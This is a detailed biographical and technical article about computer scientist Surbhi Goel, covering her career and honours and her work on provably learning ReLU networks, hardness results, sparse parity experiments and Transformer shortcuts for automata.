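# Surbhi Goel: career and research, from provable learning of neural networks to guarantees for AI systems

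## Career, honours and the question behind the research

Surbhi Goel is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who works on the theory of machine learning. Most of her research concerns neural networks, which are functions built from layers of simple units. A training procedure adjusts the units' numerical weights until the network's output fits the data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and most image-recognition systems use neural networks. Goel has spent her career studying the gap between theory and practice in training them. Training works very well in practice, but theory suggests it should often fail, because theorists can construct learning problems on which no fast algorithm finds good weights, at least under the standard assumptions of their field.

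She already framed the problem this way as a doctoral student. In a research statement on the University of Illinois' *Surbhi Goel* page, she wrote that neural networks enjoy "unprecedented practical success" while theorists understand them poorly. Nearly all of that success depends on one algorithm, gradient descent, which is hard to analyse mathematically. She planned to design other algorithms that came with proofs.

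### From Delhi to Philadelphia

Goel earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi, then moved to the University of Texas at Austin for her doctorate. Curran's *Rising Stars in Machine Learning Talk Features Surbhi Goel from UT Austin* described her as a fifth-year student in September 2019, so she would have arrived in 2015.

In 2016 she began working with Adam Klivans, a learning theorist whose postdoctoral adviser was Leslie Valiant, the founder of the mathematical study of efficient learning. They chose to study the theory of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Goel explained the choice in an interview with Evans (2026), *How UT Computer Science Shaped a Sloan Fellow*. Klivans had just returned from a sabbatical and was ready for something new. Deep learning had produced striking results since about 2012, but few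 people worked on its theory, which lagged far behind practice. The two worked on it for the rest of her PhD, and Goel says she still does.

She also credits Klivans with trusting her ability to do research before she did, at a stage when results are slow to come, and with encouraging her to work with other people. The interview is a friendly piece for the department's own website, where complaints would be unlikely, but the publication record fits her account. Klivans's curriculum vitae lists thirteen papers they wrote together, the first from 2017 and the most recent from 2025, five years after she finished her degree.

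Very few people in the computer science department worked on theoretical machine learning when Goel arrived, so in her first year she asked Alex Dimakis, a professor in electrical and computer engineering, whether she could sit in on his group's meetings. She attended until the end of her PhD without formally joining the group, and wrote papers with people she met there.

In the summer of 2019, near the end of her doctorate, Goel was a research fellow at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, during its programme on the foundations of deep learning. She later visited the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, probably during its *Special Year on Optimization, Statistics, and Theoretical Machine Learning*. The Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora led that programme in 2019–20, and Klivans took part in the spring. Goel told Evans that conversations on these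 visits led to collaborations and invitations that lasted for years.

She completed her PhD in 2020 (Klivans's curriculum vitae lists 2021, but both of her universities give 2020). Her dissertation, *Towards provably efficient algorithms for learning neural networks*, gave efficient algorithms for several simple kinds of network and proved that some other learning tasks are hard. She then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research in New York, where her work turned towards small controlled experiments with Sham Kakade, Cyril Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and Eran Malach.

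Goel then joined Penn's Department of Computer and Information Science, starting in January 2023. She was one of ten new assistant professors the department announced, and it listed her field as learning theory. She is Magerman Term Assistant Professor and a member of Penn's theory group, its ASSET Center on safe, explainable and trustworthy AI, and the Warren Center for Network and Data Sciences.

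### Honours

Goel's first sizeable award was the Bert Kay Dissertation Award, received in 2020. According to Penn CIS, it goes to the best computer science dissertation at UT Austin.

In November 2025 Goel became an AI2050 Early Career Fellow. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, launched the AI2050 programme in 2022 to fund research on how AI could benefit humanity. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Surbhi Goel Named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* that the 2025 cohort has 21 early-career and seven senior fellows, who share more than $18 million. Fellows receive three years of support and meet once a year to compare findings. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn professor named 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025) adds that the money can also cover exceptional computing needs, which matters to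 a university researcher who wants to test theory on large models. Goel's project concerns how AI systems that converse with people might recognise when they are about to fail.

Goel received a Sloan Research Fellowship in February 2026, her latest major award as of December 2026. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has given these fellowships every year since 1955 to early-career scientists in the United States and Canada. Pappas (2026) reports in *Surbhi Goel Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellow* that 126 winners were chosen from more than 1,000 nominees. Twenty-two of the winners were computer scientists. Each winner receives $75,000 over two years and, according to the Sloan Foundation's *2026 Fellows* (2026) page, can spend it on any expense that supports their research. Goel told Evans that she values the award because it "isn't tied to a single paper" but supports the direction of a researcher's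 work.

Her other honours include a J.P. Morgan AI PhD Fellowship, the Simons-Berkeley fellowship she held in Berkeley in summer 2019, Rising Star awards from the University of Maryland and the University of Illinois, and several internal fellowships at Texas. Schmidt Sciences' *Surbhi Goel* page also lists an Amazon Research Award.

In her 2019 student profile, Goel said she wanted to develop efficient training algorithms with guarantees. In 2026 she told Pappas that her main goal is "to make AI systems trustworthy", by which she means explaining and predicting their failures and guaranteeing that they stay reliable under new conditions. She still uses mathematical proof, but her emphasis has moved from how networks learn to what can be guaranteed about them after training.

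### Building a field

Goel told Evans that talking to people has been her biggest source of problems and solutions, but that she hesitated to approach anyone in her first few years as a student. Much of her community work makes it easier for younger researchers to enter the field. With Nika Haghtalab and Ellen Vitercik, she founded the Learning Theory Alliance (LeT-All), a mentoring and networking initiative for people who study the mathematics of learning. In an invitation to its autumn 2024 mentoring workshop, Pike-Burke, Lykouris and colleagues listed five senior advisers, including Peter Bartlett and Avrim Blum, and especially encouraged students from underrepresented backgrounds to apply.

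At the 2021 Conference on Learning Theory, the field's main annual meeting, an informal workshop with ties to the Learning Theory Alliance combined 15-minute talks on recent results with speed-networking, mentoring tables and games. In November 2025, Goel shared the announcement of the alliance's seventh mentoring workshop, a free online event on using AI for research, learning and communication.

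She also returned to the Simons Institute in the academic year 2024–25 to help organise its special year on large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots. IVADO, a Montreal AI consortium that took part in the second half of the programme, listed trustworthiness, interpretability, safety, security, fairness, law and regulation among the topics. In 2026 Goel was a plenary speaker at the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference.

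At Penn she teaches the department's foundational machine learning course, CIS 5200, every spring. In autumn 2023 she added a graduate seminar she had designed, CIS 7000: Foundations of Modern Machine Learning, which takes a mathematical approach to current AI. *Surbhi Goel Explains How ChatGPT Actually Works* (Scheffler, 2024) covers a talk she gave to a wider audience at Penn's Women in Data Science conference in February 2024. Goel started from the simplest possible language model and built up to the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. She warned that such models remain something of a "black box" even to the people who design them.

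### Why training should be hard

A single unit of a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The most popular kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights 2 and −1, for example, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 = 5, so the unit outputs 5. The inputs 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so the unit outputs 0. A network feeds the outputs of one layer of units into the next, and with enough units it can approximate almost any function.

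Finding the weights is the hard part. Gradient descent starts from random weights, measures the error on the data, computes which way to change each weight to reduce that error, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. Each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where *L* is the error, ∇*L* is its slope and η controls the step size. The version commonly used, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

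This procedure would reliably reach the lowest error if the error formed a single smooth bowl, but a neural network's error does not have that shape. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so the best settings come in several equivalent copies. A setting halfway between two copies is usually worse than either. Mathematicians call such a landscape non-convex, and a method that only moves downhill can get stuck before it reaches the lowest point.

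Theorists therefore ask for more than good results on a benchmark. An algorithm provably learns a class of functions if, for any error ε and failure probability δ the user chooses, the function it outputs has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It is efficient if the data and time it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ. For inputs of size 50, a polynomial-time algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs 2,500, while an exponential-time algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a quadrillion.

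Goel wrote in her dissertation that gradient descent and its variants, the standard training methods, have "almost no provable guarantees", and that even very basic networks posed open problems. In her abstract for Georgia Tech's *ARC Colloquium* (2020), she noted that learning neural networks is intractable in the worst case, and that positive results get around this by making assumptions about the inputs and the errors in the labels. Real data are presumably easier to learn from than the worst case. The difficulty is to say precisely how, and to show that this is enough for a fast algorithm to succeed.

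The sparse parity problem shows where the difficulty comes from. Someone secretly picks *k* positions in a string of *n* bits, each a 0 or a 1. Any string of that length is then labelled "odd" if an odd number of the bits in those positions are 1, and "even" otherwise. A learner sees random strings with their labels and has to work out which positions were picked. The problem is called sparse because *k* is much smaller than *n*.

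With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are (50 × 49 × 48)/6 = 19,600 possible sets of positions. Each label is one odd-or-even answer, and 15 such answers can distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities, so about 15 examples carry enough information to identify the right set if no label is wrong. Random examples come close to this limit. Any wrong set gives a different label from the right one on exactly half of all strings, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. On average, 0.6 wrong sets remain after 15 examples and fewer than 0.02 after 20.

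Finding the right set is harder, because a partly correct guess predicts the label no better than a coin flip. Suppose the secret positions are 3, 17 and 41, and the learner guesses 3, 17 and 42. The guess gives the right label only when bits 41 and 42 are equal, which is half the time. A guess with all three positions wrong is also right half the time. Only the exact set does better than chance, and it gives the right label every time.

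If the label were instead the majority value of the three secret bits, each of those bits alone would predict it 75% of the time, and a learner could identify them one by one. With parity, knowing only some of the secret bits doesn't help predict the label. Gradient descent relies on slightly better guesses producing lower error, so on parity it has almost no slope to follow.

A computer can try all 19,600 sets, but this quickly becomes impractical as the problem grows. With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, 78 examples would in principle contain enough information, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets to check. If every label is correct, a solver can avoid the search by treating each example as a linear equation in odd-and-even arithmetic and solving somewhat more than *n* of them together. That method fails when a small share of the labels are wrong, and gradient descent does not work by solving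 equations. In her later experiments, Goel trained ordinary networks on sparse parity to see what gradient descent does when the signal is this faint.

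## Proofs about which neural networks can be learned efficiently

Goel's doctoral work begins with the smallest possible network, a single ReLU, and builds up to networks with two layers of nonlinear units. For each kind, she looked for either an algorithm with a guarantee or a proof that no fast algorithm is likely to exist. The results in *Towards provably efficient algorithms for learning neural networks* depend less on the size of the network than on the distribution of the inputs and how wrong the labels may be.

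### Arbitrary labels and noisy averages

In the easiest version of the learning problem, some function in the chosen class produced every label, so a perfect fit exists. Theorists call this the realizable case. Agnostic learning drops that assumption. The labels may be arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary, and perhaps no ReLU fits them well. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best function in the class. If *opt* is the lowest average error any function in the class achieves, the learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function *h* with

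error(*h*) ≤ *opt* + ε.

If the best ReLU has an error of 0.20 and ε is 0.01, an error of 0.21 is good enough. The learner can be "improper", meaning that it may return any function a computer can evaluate quickly, even one that is not a ReLU. This is often much easier than "proper" learning, which requires returning a member of the class.

A statistical query (SQ) algorithm has access to the data only through averages. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the data, such as how often bit 3 agrees with the label, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Gradient descent fits this description closely, because each gradient is an average over examples that a finite sample gives only approximately. An SQ lower bound is a proof that every SQ algorithm needs at least a certain number of queries.

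The proof for sparse parity is a counting argument. For any quantity between −1 and 1, at most 1/τ² possible secret sets can shift its average by more than τ. The same uninformative answer is accurate enough for all the others, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. In the earlier example of ten secret positions among 1,000 bits, there are 2.6 × 10²³ candidates. An average over a million examples is accurate to about 0.001, so each query rules out at most a million candidates, and the algorithm needs roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁷ queries.

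This argument does not rely on any unproven assumption, but it applies only to algorithms that use averages over the examples. It does not cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as the method that solves equations when the labels have no errors.

### Learning a single ReLU

*Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (Goel, Kanade and colleagues, 2016) gave the first agnostic algorithm for a single ReLU that runs in time polynomial in the number of inputs. The algorithm works for any distribution of input vectors **x** of length 1, and the weight vector **w** may have length at most 1.

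The algorithm searches for a polynomial that approximates the ReLU, rather than for the weights, because the error is not convex in the weights.

Because of the limits on length, the weighted sum *t* = **w**·**x** lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU's output, max(0, *t*), equals (*t* + |*t*|)/2. Jackson's theorem, a classical result about approximation, guarantees that a polynomial of degree O(1/ε), meaning at most some constant times 1/ε, stays within ε of this function on that interval. The degree has to be this high because a polynomial is smooth and the ReLU has a sharp corner at zero.

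Putting **w**·**x** back in place of *t* gives a polynomial in the original inputs, and the learner treats its coefficients as the unknowns. Predictions are linear in those coefficients, so the error forms a single bowl and a standard solver can find its lowest point. But with 100 inputs and degree 10, there are about 10²⁰ products of inputs, each with its own unknown coefficient.

A kernel method avoids writing them out. The solver only needs the dot product between two expanded inputs, which equals

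1 + (**x**·**x**′) + (**x**·**x**′)² + … + (**x**·**x**′)^*d*,

where *d* is the degree. A computer gets this from one ordinary dot product and a few multiplications. The best polynomial is also always a weighted combination of the training examples, so the solver has to find only one number per example.

The number of examples the algorithm needs depends on the size of the polynomial's coefficients, and the sum of their squares can reach 2^O(1/ε). The total running time is therefore 2^O(1/ε) · *n*^O(1) for *n* inputs.

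Suppose the hidden constant in the exponent is 1. At ε = 0.1 the first factor is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. At ε = 0.01 it is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is too large for any computer to handle. Adding inputs slows the algorithm far less. If the second factor is *n*³, doubling the number of inputs makes the algorithm eight times slower at any accuracy. The method therefore suits problems that have many inputs and need only modest accuracy. Its running time stays polynomial in *n* as long as ε shrinks no faster than 1/log *n*.

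The 2016 algorithm also gives a "reliable" guarantee, which limits how often it predicts a positive value when the true label is zero. Goel and colleagues had in mind cases such as a newspaper that scores readers' comments and would rather reject a borderline comment than publish an abusive one. For a sum of *k* ReLUs, the running time rises to 2^O(√*k*/ε) · *n*^O(1). Goel later showed that networks with one hidden layer can be learned without the exponential running time if most of the variation in the inputs lies along a few directions.

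### Alphatron

Goel and Klivans (2017) added another layer in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm, Alphatron, learns networks in which *k* hidden units feed one output unit. Each hidden unit applies a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The output unit applies a function *u* that is known to the learner, never decreases, and has slope at most *L*.

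To handle the extra layer, Goel and Klivans stopped allowing arbitrary labels. Alphatron requires the labels for each input to average to the network's true output. If the network outputs 0.7, for example, the label might be 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the other 30%. The amount of noise can vary between inputs.

The algorithm keeps one number αᵢ for each of the *m* training examples, starting from zero. Its prediction for an input **x** is

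*h*(**x**) = *u*(Σᵢ αᵢ *K*(**x**, **x**ᵢ)),

where *K* is a kernel like the one above. In each round it compares its predictions with the labels and updates every number:

αᵢ ← αᵢ + (λ/*m*)(*y*ᵢ − *h*(**x**ᵢ)).

The algorithm raises an example's weight when the label is higher than the prediction and lowers it when the label is lower. The step size λ is 1/*L*. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the version that did best on data it had set aside.

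Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error would multiply each correction by the slope of *u*, which can make the correction tiny even when the error is large. Suppose *u* is a sigmoid and the prediction is 0.999 when the label is 0. The prediction is almost as wrong as possible, but the sigmoid's slope there is about 0.001, so gradient descent barely moves. Squared error can also have exponentially many bad local minima, even for a single sigmoid.

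Alphatron leaves the slope out of its corrections. This amounts to gradient descent on a different error function, which is convex because *u* never decreases. Under the noise assumption, the labels average out to the true network's output, so the corrections at the true network average out to zero and it minimizes both error functions. With arbitrary labels, the minimum of the convex function could be far from the best fit.

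Alphatron's running time is polynomial in *n*, *k*, *L* and 1/ε. With hidden ReLUs instead of sigmoids, it needs 2^O(*kL*/ε) examples, again because of the ReLU's sharp corner. Goel and Klivans call the sigmoid result "assumption-free". This is true of the network's structure and nearly true of the inputs, which need only lie in the unit ball, but the algorithm still needs the noise condition, a known output function and hidden weights of bounded length. Goel and Klivans argue that some such limits are unavoidable because, with much longer weights, the task comes close to one that earlier researchers had tied to the security of cryptographic systems.

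Goel also found a simple iterative algorithm for learning convolutional networks with one hidden layer, which apply the same small filter across an image. The algorithm recovers the network's actual weights for filter layouts common in computer vision. Restricted Boltzmann machines model a probability distribution instead of predicting labels, and Goel gave the first algorithm for learning them when all their interactions are non-negative and their biases are arbitrary.

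### Why Gaussian inputs make one ReLU hard

Goel proved that agnostically learning a single ReLU is hard even when the inputs are Gaussian (independent bell-curve values), an assumption theorists use to make many learning problems easier.

The 2016 algorithm does not contradict this, because a Gaussian vector with *n* coordinates has a length of about √*n*, far outside the unit sphere. Shrinking the inputs to length 1 shrinks the ReLU's output by the same factor, so the learner has to be √*n* times more precise. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the precision required. Goel and colleagues had found a similar obstacle in 2016 for inputs made of bits, whose length also grows with √*n*.

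The hardness comes from sparse parity. Suppose an adversary secretly picks two Gaussian inputs and labels an example +1 if they have the same sign and −1 otherwise. A ReLU that adds those two inputs outputs 0.80 on average when the signs agree and 0.33 when they differ, so its output carries a little information about the label. With the best rescaling, its mean squared error is about 0.945, compared with 1 for a function that always outputs 0. No function that omits either secret input can have an error below 1.

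A learner that guarantees *opt* + 0.01 must therefore find both secret inputs. A computer could find two by trying every pair, but the argument also works for larger even numbers of secret inputs, with a smaller gap, and still holds when some labels are randomly wrong. A fast agnostic learner for one ReLU would thus solve sparse parity with noise quickly, which theorists widely believe to be impossible. The failure of gradient descent does not depend on that belief, because the counting argument for statistical queries applies. Goel's dissertation states this failure as unconditional.

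The same dissertation contains an algorithm that runs in fully polynomial time for Gaussian inputs and achieves a constant-factor approximation. It works for every isotropic log-concave distribution, a family of well-behaved distributions with equal spread in all directions. Its guarantee has the form

error(*h*) ≤ *C* · *opt* + ε

for some constant *C*. In the parity example this demands almost nothing. If *C* is 2, any error below 1.89 will do, and always answering 0 satisfies it without finding the secret inputs. If some ReLU fits the data with an error of 0.01, however, the algorithm has to get close to 0.02, which is a useful result. One ReLU is easy to learn roughly when a ReLU describes the data well. The hard cases are those in which even the best ReLU barely beats a constant.

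### What the hardness results rest on

As a doctoral student, Goel wrote *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) with Klivans, Pasin Manurangsi and Daniel Reichman. They studied proper learning, where the algorithm has to output actual weights, and proved that finding the single ReLU with the lowest squared error on a given data set is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Santanu Dey, Guanyi Wang and Yao Xie independently proved the same result. Goel and her co-authors also proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can get within a large multiplicative factor of the lowest error.

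Their proof turns a known NP-hard problem, set cover, into training data. Imagine a county that wants to build as few fire stations as possible while covering every town. Give each possible station a weight, −1 if the county builds it and 0 if not. For each town, add an example that the ReLU fits only if

max(0, 1 + the sum of the weights of stations near the town) = 0,

which holds as soon as one nearby station exists. For each station, add an example that the ReLU fits only if the county does not build it, with a very small penalty otherwise. The lowest possible training error then counts the fewest stations that cover every town, so anyone who could always find the best ReLU could also solve set cover.

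If one ReLU fits the data perfectly, linear programming can find it in polynomial time. For any fixed number of ReLUs greater than one, finding the weights is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

In 2020, Goel and colleagues also studied how the running time must grow as ε shrinks when weights and labels are bounded. NP-hardness alone cannot determine this, so they used stronger assumptions. For two or more ReLUs with a perfect fit, they assumed the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH). Under this hypothesis, no algorithm running in 2^o(*n*) time, which grows more slowly than every exponential 2^(*cn*) with *c* > 0, can distinguish logical formulas with *n* true-or-false variables that some assignment satisfies from those in which every assignment breaks at least a fixed share of the clauses. For the best single ReLU without a perfect fit, they introduced a new hypothesis about finding,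 even approximately, the densest group of κ vertices in a network.

| Result | What it rests on | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent cannot agnostically learn one ReLU on Gaussian inputs | No unproven assumption | Stands |
| No fast algorithm agnostically learns one ReLU on Gaussian inputs or on bits | Hardness of sparse parity with noise | No known break of the assumption |
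| Finding the best single ReLU, or a perfect fit with two or more, is NP-hard | Proved outright; rules out fast algorithms if P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Two or more ReLUs with a perfect fit need time exponential in 1/ε | Gap-ETH | Lost its support |
| The best single ReLU needs time exponential in 1/ε² | Densest-subgraph hypothesis | Lost its support |

The last two rows changed in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment satisfies a formula whose clauses have three variables each. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the new algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Its running time, 2^O(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*) times a polynomial, is only slightly below exponential, which is enough to refute ETH. Anthropic's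 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler one a month later.

Refuting ETH also refutes Gap-ETH, because an algorithm that decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment can also tell Gap-ETH's two cases apart. The new algorithm also refutes the densest-subgraph hypothesis, which concerns networks in which each vertex has a bounded number of links. A formula can describe such a network with one variable per vertex, one per link, and a circuit that counts them, and its size grows only in proportion to the number of vertices. The algorithm therefore solves the problem exactly in less than exponential time, which the hypothesis ruled out even for approximate answers.

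The 2020 paper's separation between proper and improper learning is among the results left without a proof. The 2016 algorithm takes 2^O(1/ε) time when it is allowed to return a polynomial. Under the densest-subgraph hypothesis, returning a ReLU had to take time exponential in 1/ε², which made proper learning strictly harder. Proper learning may still be harder, but the proof relies on a false premise. As Fortnow points out, the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false.

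The refutation also doesn't help anyone train a network faster today. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

The NP-hardness proofs do not use ETH, and they rule out efficient algorithms unless P = NP. In November 2026, Fortnow still listed the P versus NP question among the problems AI had not solved (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity).

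The noisy-parity assumption also appears not to have been refuted, though the evidence is weaker. The refutation of ETH does not directly affect it. Trying every set of *k* positions takes about *n*^*k* steps, which for small *k* is already far fewer than the new 3-SAT algorithm needs on *n* variables. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles mentions noisy parity. But the catalogue dates from 7 October, before the refutation of ETH, and several other long-standing assumptions were refuted that autumn.

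### Several ReLUs on Gaussian inputs

The NP-hardness proofs use data sets built to encode puzzles such as the fire-station problem. Goel and colleagues call such data "pathological" in the 2020 paper. They also note that their results do not apply to networks with far more units than examples, which polynomial-time algorithms can train to fit the data perfectly.

In 2023, Goel returned to stronger assumptions about the data in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, written with Sitan Chen, Zehao Dou, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka. They assumed Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels given by a weighted sum of *k* ReLUs. Their algorithm learns the function in polynomial time for any fixed *k*, although the exponent in the running time grows very quickly with *k*. Earlier polynomial-time methods needed further conditions, such as positive output weights. Later that year, Ilias Diakonikolas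 and Daniel Kane reduced the running time to (*nk*/ε)^O(*k*), which is close to the best possible for algorithms that use only averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input.

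## Experiments on how networks learn parity and simulate automata

Most of Goel's doctoral proofs concern algorithms that she and her co-authors designed to have provable guarantees. At Microsoft Research she turned to the networks and training methods that practitioners use. She and her collaborators trained networks on small artificial tasks with known solutions, then looked for a theorem that explained the results. Because they knew the solution, they could check whether a network was able to represent it. If a network could represent the solution but still failed to learn it, the problem was in the training.

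Goel wrote the 2022 parity paper with four of her main collaborators in this period: Sham Kakade of Harvard and Microsoft, Cyril Zhang of Microsoft, Benjamin Edelman of Harvard and Eran Malach of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Goel, Edelman, Kakade and Zhang had already written together about how Transformers pick out a few relevant inputs from many. Malach and Boaz Barak of Harvard joined them for the parity paper.

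### Parity: a long plateau and a sudden drop

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks could learn sparse parity, in which *k* secret bits out of *n* decide the label. They tried 15 architecture configurations, mostly small networks with ReLU or polynomial units, on problems with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were secret. They also varied the starting weights, the error function and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024 examples per step.

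For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of 25 trials. This low threshold shows that training can succeed, but not that it usually does. Transformers needed batches of at least 16 examples.

In almost every architecture, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. The network seemed to be guessing at random until it found the answer by chance. The number of steps could not rule this out, because 30 bits and four secret positions give only 27,405 possible sets, and a program that tried one set per step would also finish in time.

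Other measurements do count against random search. A random search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, so some runs should have finished almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Runs that began from the same weights took similar times even when they saw different examples, which suggests that the starting weights largely determined the outcome. If training were a random search, a wider network would make more guesses at once, so adding width should have kept shortening the search, but beyond a certain width it stopped helping.

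Barak and colleagues also found that during the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the error stayed flat, so the network was making progress that was not visible in its accuracy.

### The Fourier gap

The explanation lies in the first gradient. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the label is the product of the secret bits. Take 51 bits, of which two, *A* and *B*, are secret, and a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. The unit is "on" when most of the bits are +1. If training rewards the unit for agreeing with the label, the push on each weight is the average of

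label × that weight's bit,

counting only the examples on which the unit is on and treating the rest as zero.

For the weight on *A*, this product is *A* · *B* · *A*, which equals *B* because *A* times itself is always 1. When most bits are +1, *B* is slightly more likely to be +1 than -1, and the average comes to about 0.056. For an irrelevant bit *C*, the product is *A* · *B* · *C*. The product of three bits is much less correlated with the majority, so the average is only about 0.001 in size. The push on the secret bits is 49 times stronger than on an irrelevant bit, although the unit cannot yet predict the label at all.

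With *k* secret bits, a relevant weight's gradient depends on an average involving a product of *k* − 1 bits, and an irrelevant weight's on one involving a product of *k* + 1. Mathematicians call these averages Fourier coefficients, and Barak and colleagues call the difference in their sizes a Fourier gap. The gap shrinks quickly as *k* grows. With four secret bits out of 51, the two gradients are about 0.0011 and 0.00007 in size. An average over 1,000 examples is accurate to about 0.02, which is good enough for two secret bits, but for four the learner needs millions of examples.

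The main theorem therefore requires batches on the order of *n*^*k* examples per step. For *n* = 31 and *k* = 4, *n*^*k* is more than 900,000. The theorem also requires an even *k*, an odd *n* and starting weights of exactly +1 or −1. The experiments succeeded with three secret bits, with ordinary random starting weights and with a single example per step. At the theorem's batch size, one step is enough to reveal the secret bits, so the theorem does not explain the plateau.

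For that, Barak and colleagues analysed an artificial network that splits the inputs into *k* groups, with one secret bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. On average, only the *k* relevant weights move, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If all of them start at 1 and *k* is 3, each weight *w* follows

d*w*/d*t* = *w*², so *w* = 1/(1 − *t*).

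The weight only doubles by *t* = 0.5 but reaches ten times its starting value by *t* = 0.9. With 100 bits in each group, the other 99 together outweigh the relevant bit at first, and the error stays above 49% for about two-thirds of the run. The share of the run with error above 49% approaches 100% as the groups get larger. For this network, the proof that training succeeds holds for any batch size, including one.

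### Automata and shortcuts

Goel's next Microsoft project was about how Transformers carry out computations that seem to need many sequential steps. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and input. A parity counter, for example, has two states, "odd" and "even", and switches between them whenever it reads a 1. A recurrent network, the older design for processing sequences, can simulate an automaton directly because it reads one input at a time and updates an internal state. A Transformer instead processes all positions at once and has far fewer layers than there are symbols in its input.

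Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a Transformer can simulate any finite automaton over *T* steps with about log *T* layers. They call any solution with far fewer than *T* layers a shortcut. The network uses tables that give an input's effect on every possible state, so it does not need to know the current state.

In a corridor of four rooms, for example, the inputs might be "left" and "right", with a step into the end wall doing nothing. "Right" sends rooms 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 3, 4, 4, and "left" sends them to 1, 1, 2, 3. "Right, then left" combines into a single table that sends them to 1, 2, 3, 3, while "left, then right" sends them to 2, 2, 3, 4. Applying the first combined table and then the second gives 2, 2, 3, 3, the effect of all four moves. Each layer can double the number of moves a table covers, so seven layers are enough for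 100 moves and ten for 1,000. The network can build the tables for all positions in parallel and look up the starting room at the end.

Some automata need even fewer layers. For parity, a single layer can count the 1s in the sequence and check whether the count is odd. The corridor needs two layers, however long it is, provided the network can also take maximums. More generally, the classical Krohn–Rhodes theorem breaks automata down into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. If the only parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that can be overwritten, the automaton is "solvable", and the number of layers depends on its number of states but not on *T*.

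The exceptions include an automaton that tracks the order of five objects as someone shuffles them. Liu and colleagues showed that no Transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can simulate a non-solvable automaton on long sequences, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. TC⁰ circuits have a fixed number of layers, and their gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC¹ circuits use only simple gates with a few inputs each, but their depth may grow with log *T*. A single pass through a fixed-depth Transformer is a TC⁰ computation, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) also notes, and tracking the five objects is as hard as anything in NC¹.

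Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but the question appears to be open. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) describes the separation as unproven. AI systems proved several long-sought lower bounds in November, but none of those Aaronson lists in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) is about these classes. The limit on Transformers therefore holds only if the classes differ, though later papers sometimes omit this condition. *M²RNN* (2026), for instance, treats it as fact that a Transformer that answers in one pass cannot do such tracking tasks.

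### Can training find the shortcuts?

Gradient descent may not find suitable weights even when a proof shows that they exist. Liu and colleagues trained Transformers with one to 16 layers on 19 automata, including counters, bracket matching, corridors and shuffles of four or five objects. Each sequence had 100 inputs. More than 10³⁰ such sequences are possible and each network was given at most a million, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

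For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Harder automata needed more layers, as the theory predicts. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes rose and then fell. Because all the sequences had the same length, the test could not show whether the depth a shuffle needs grows with length. Sixteen layers is more than twice the seven that pairwise composition uses for 100 inputs.

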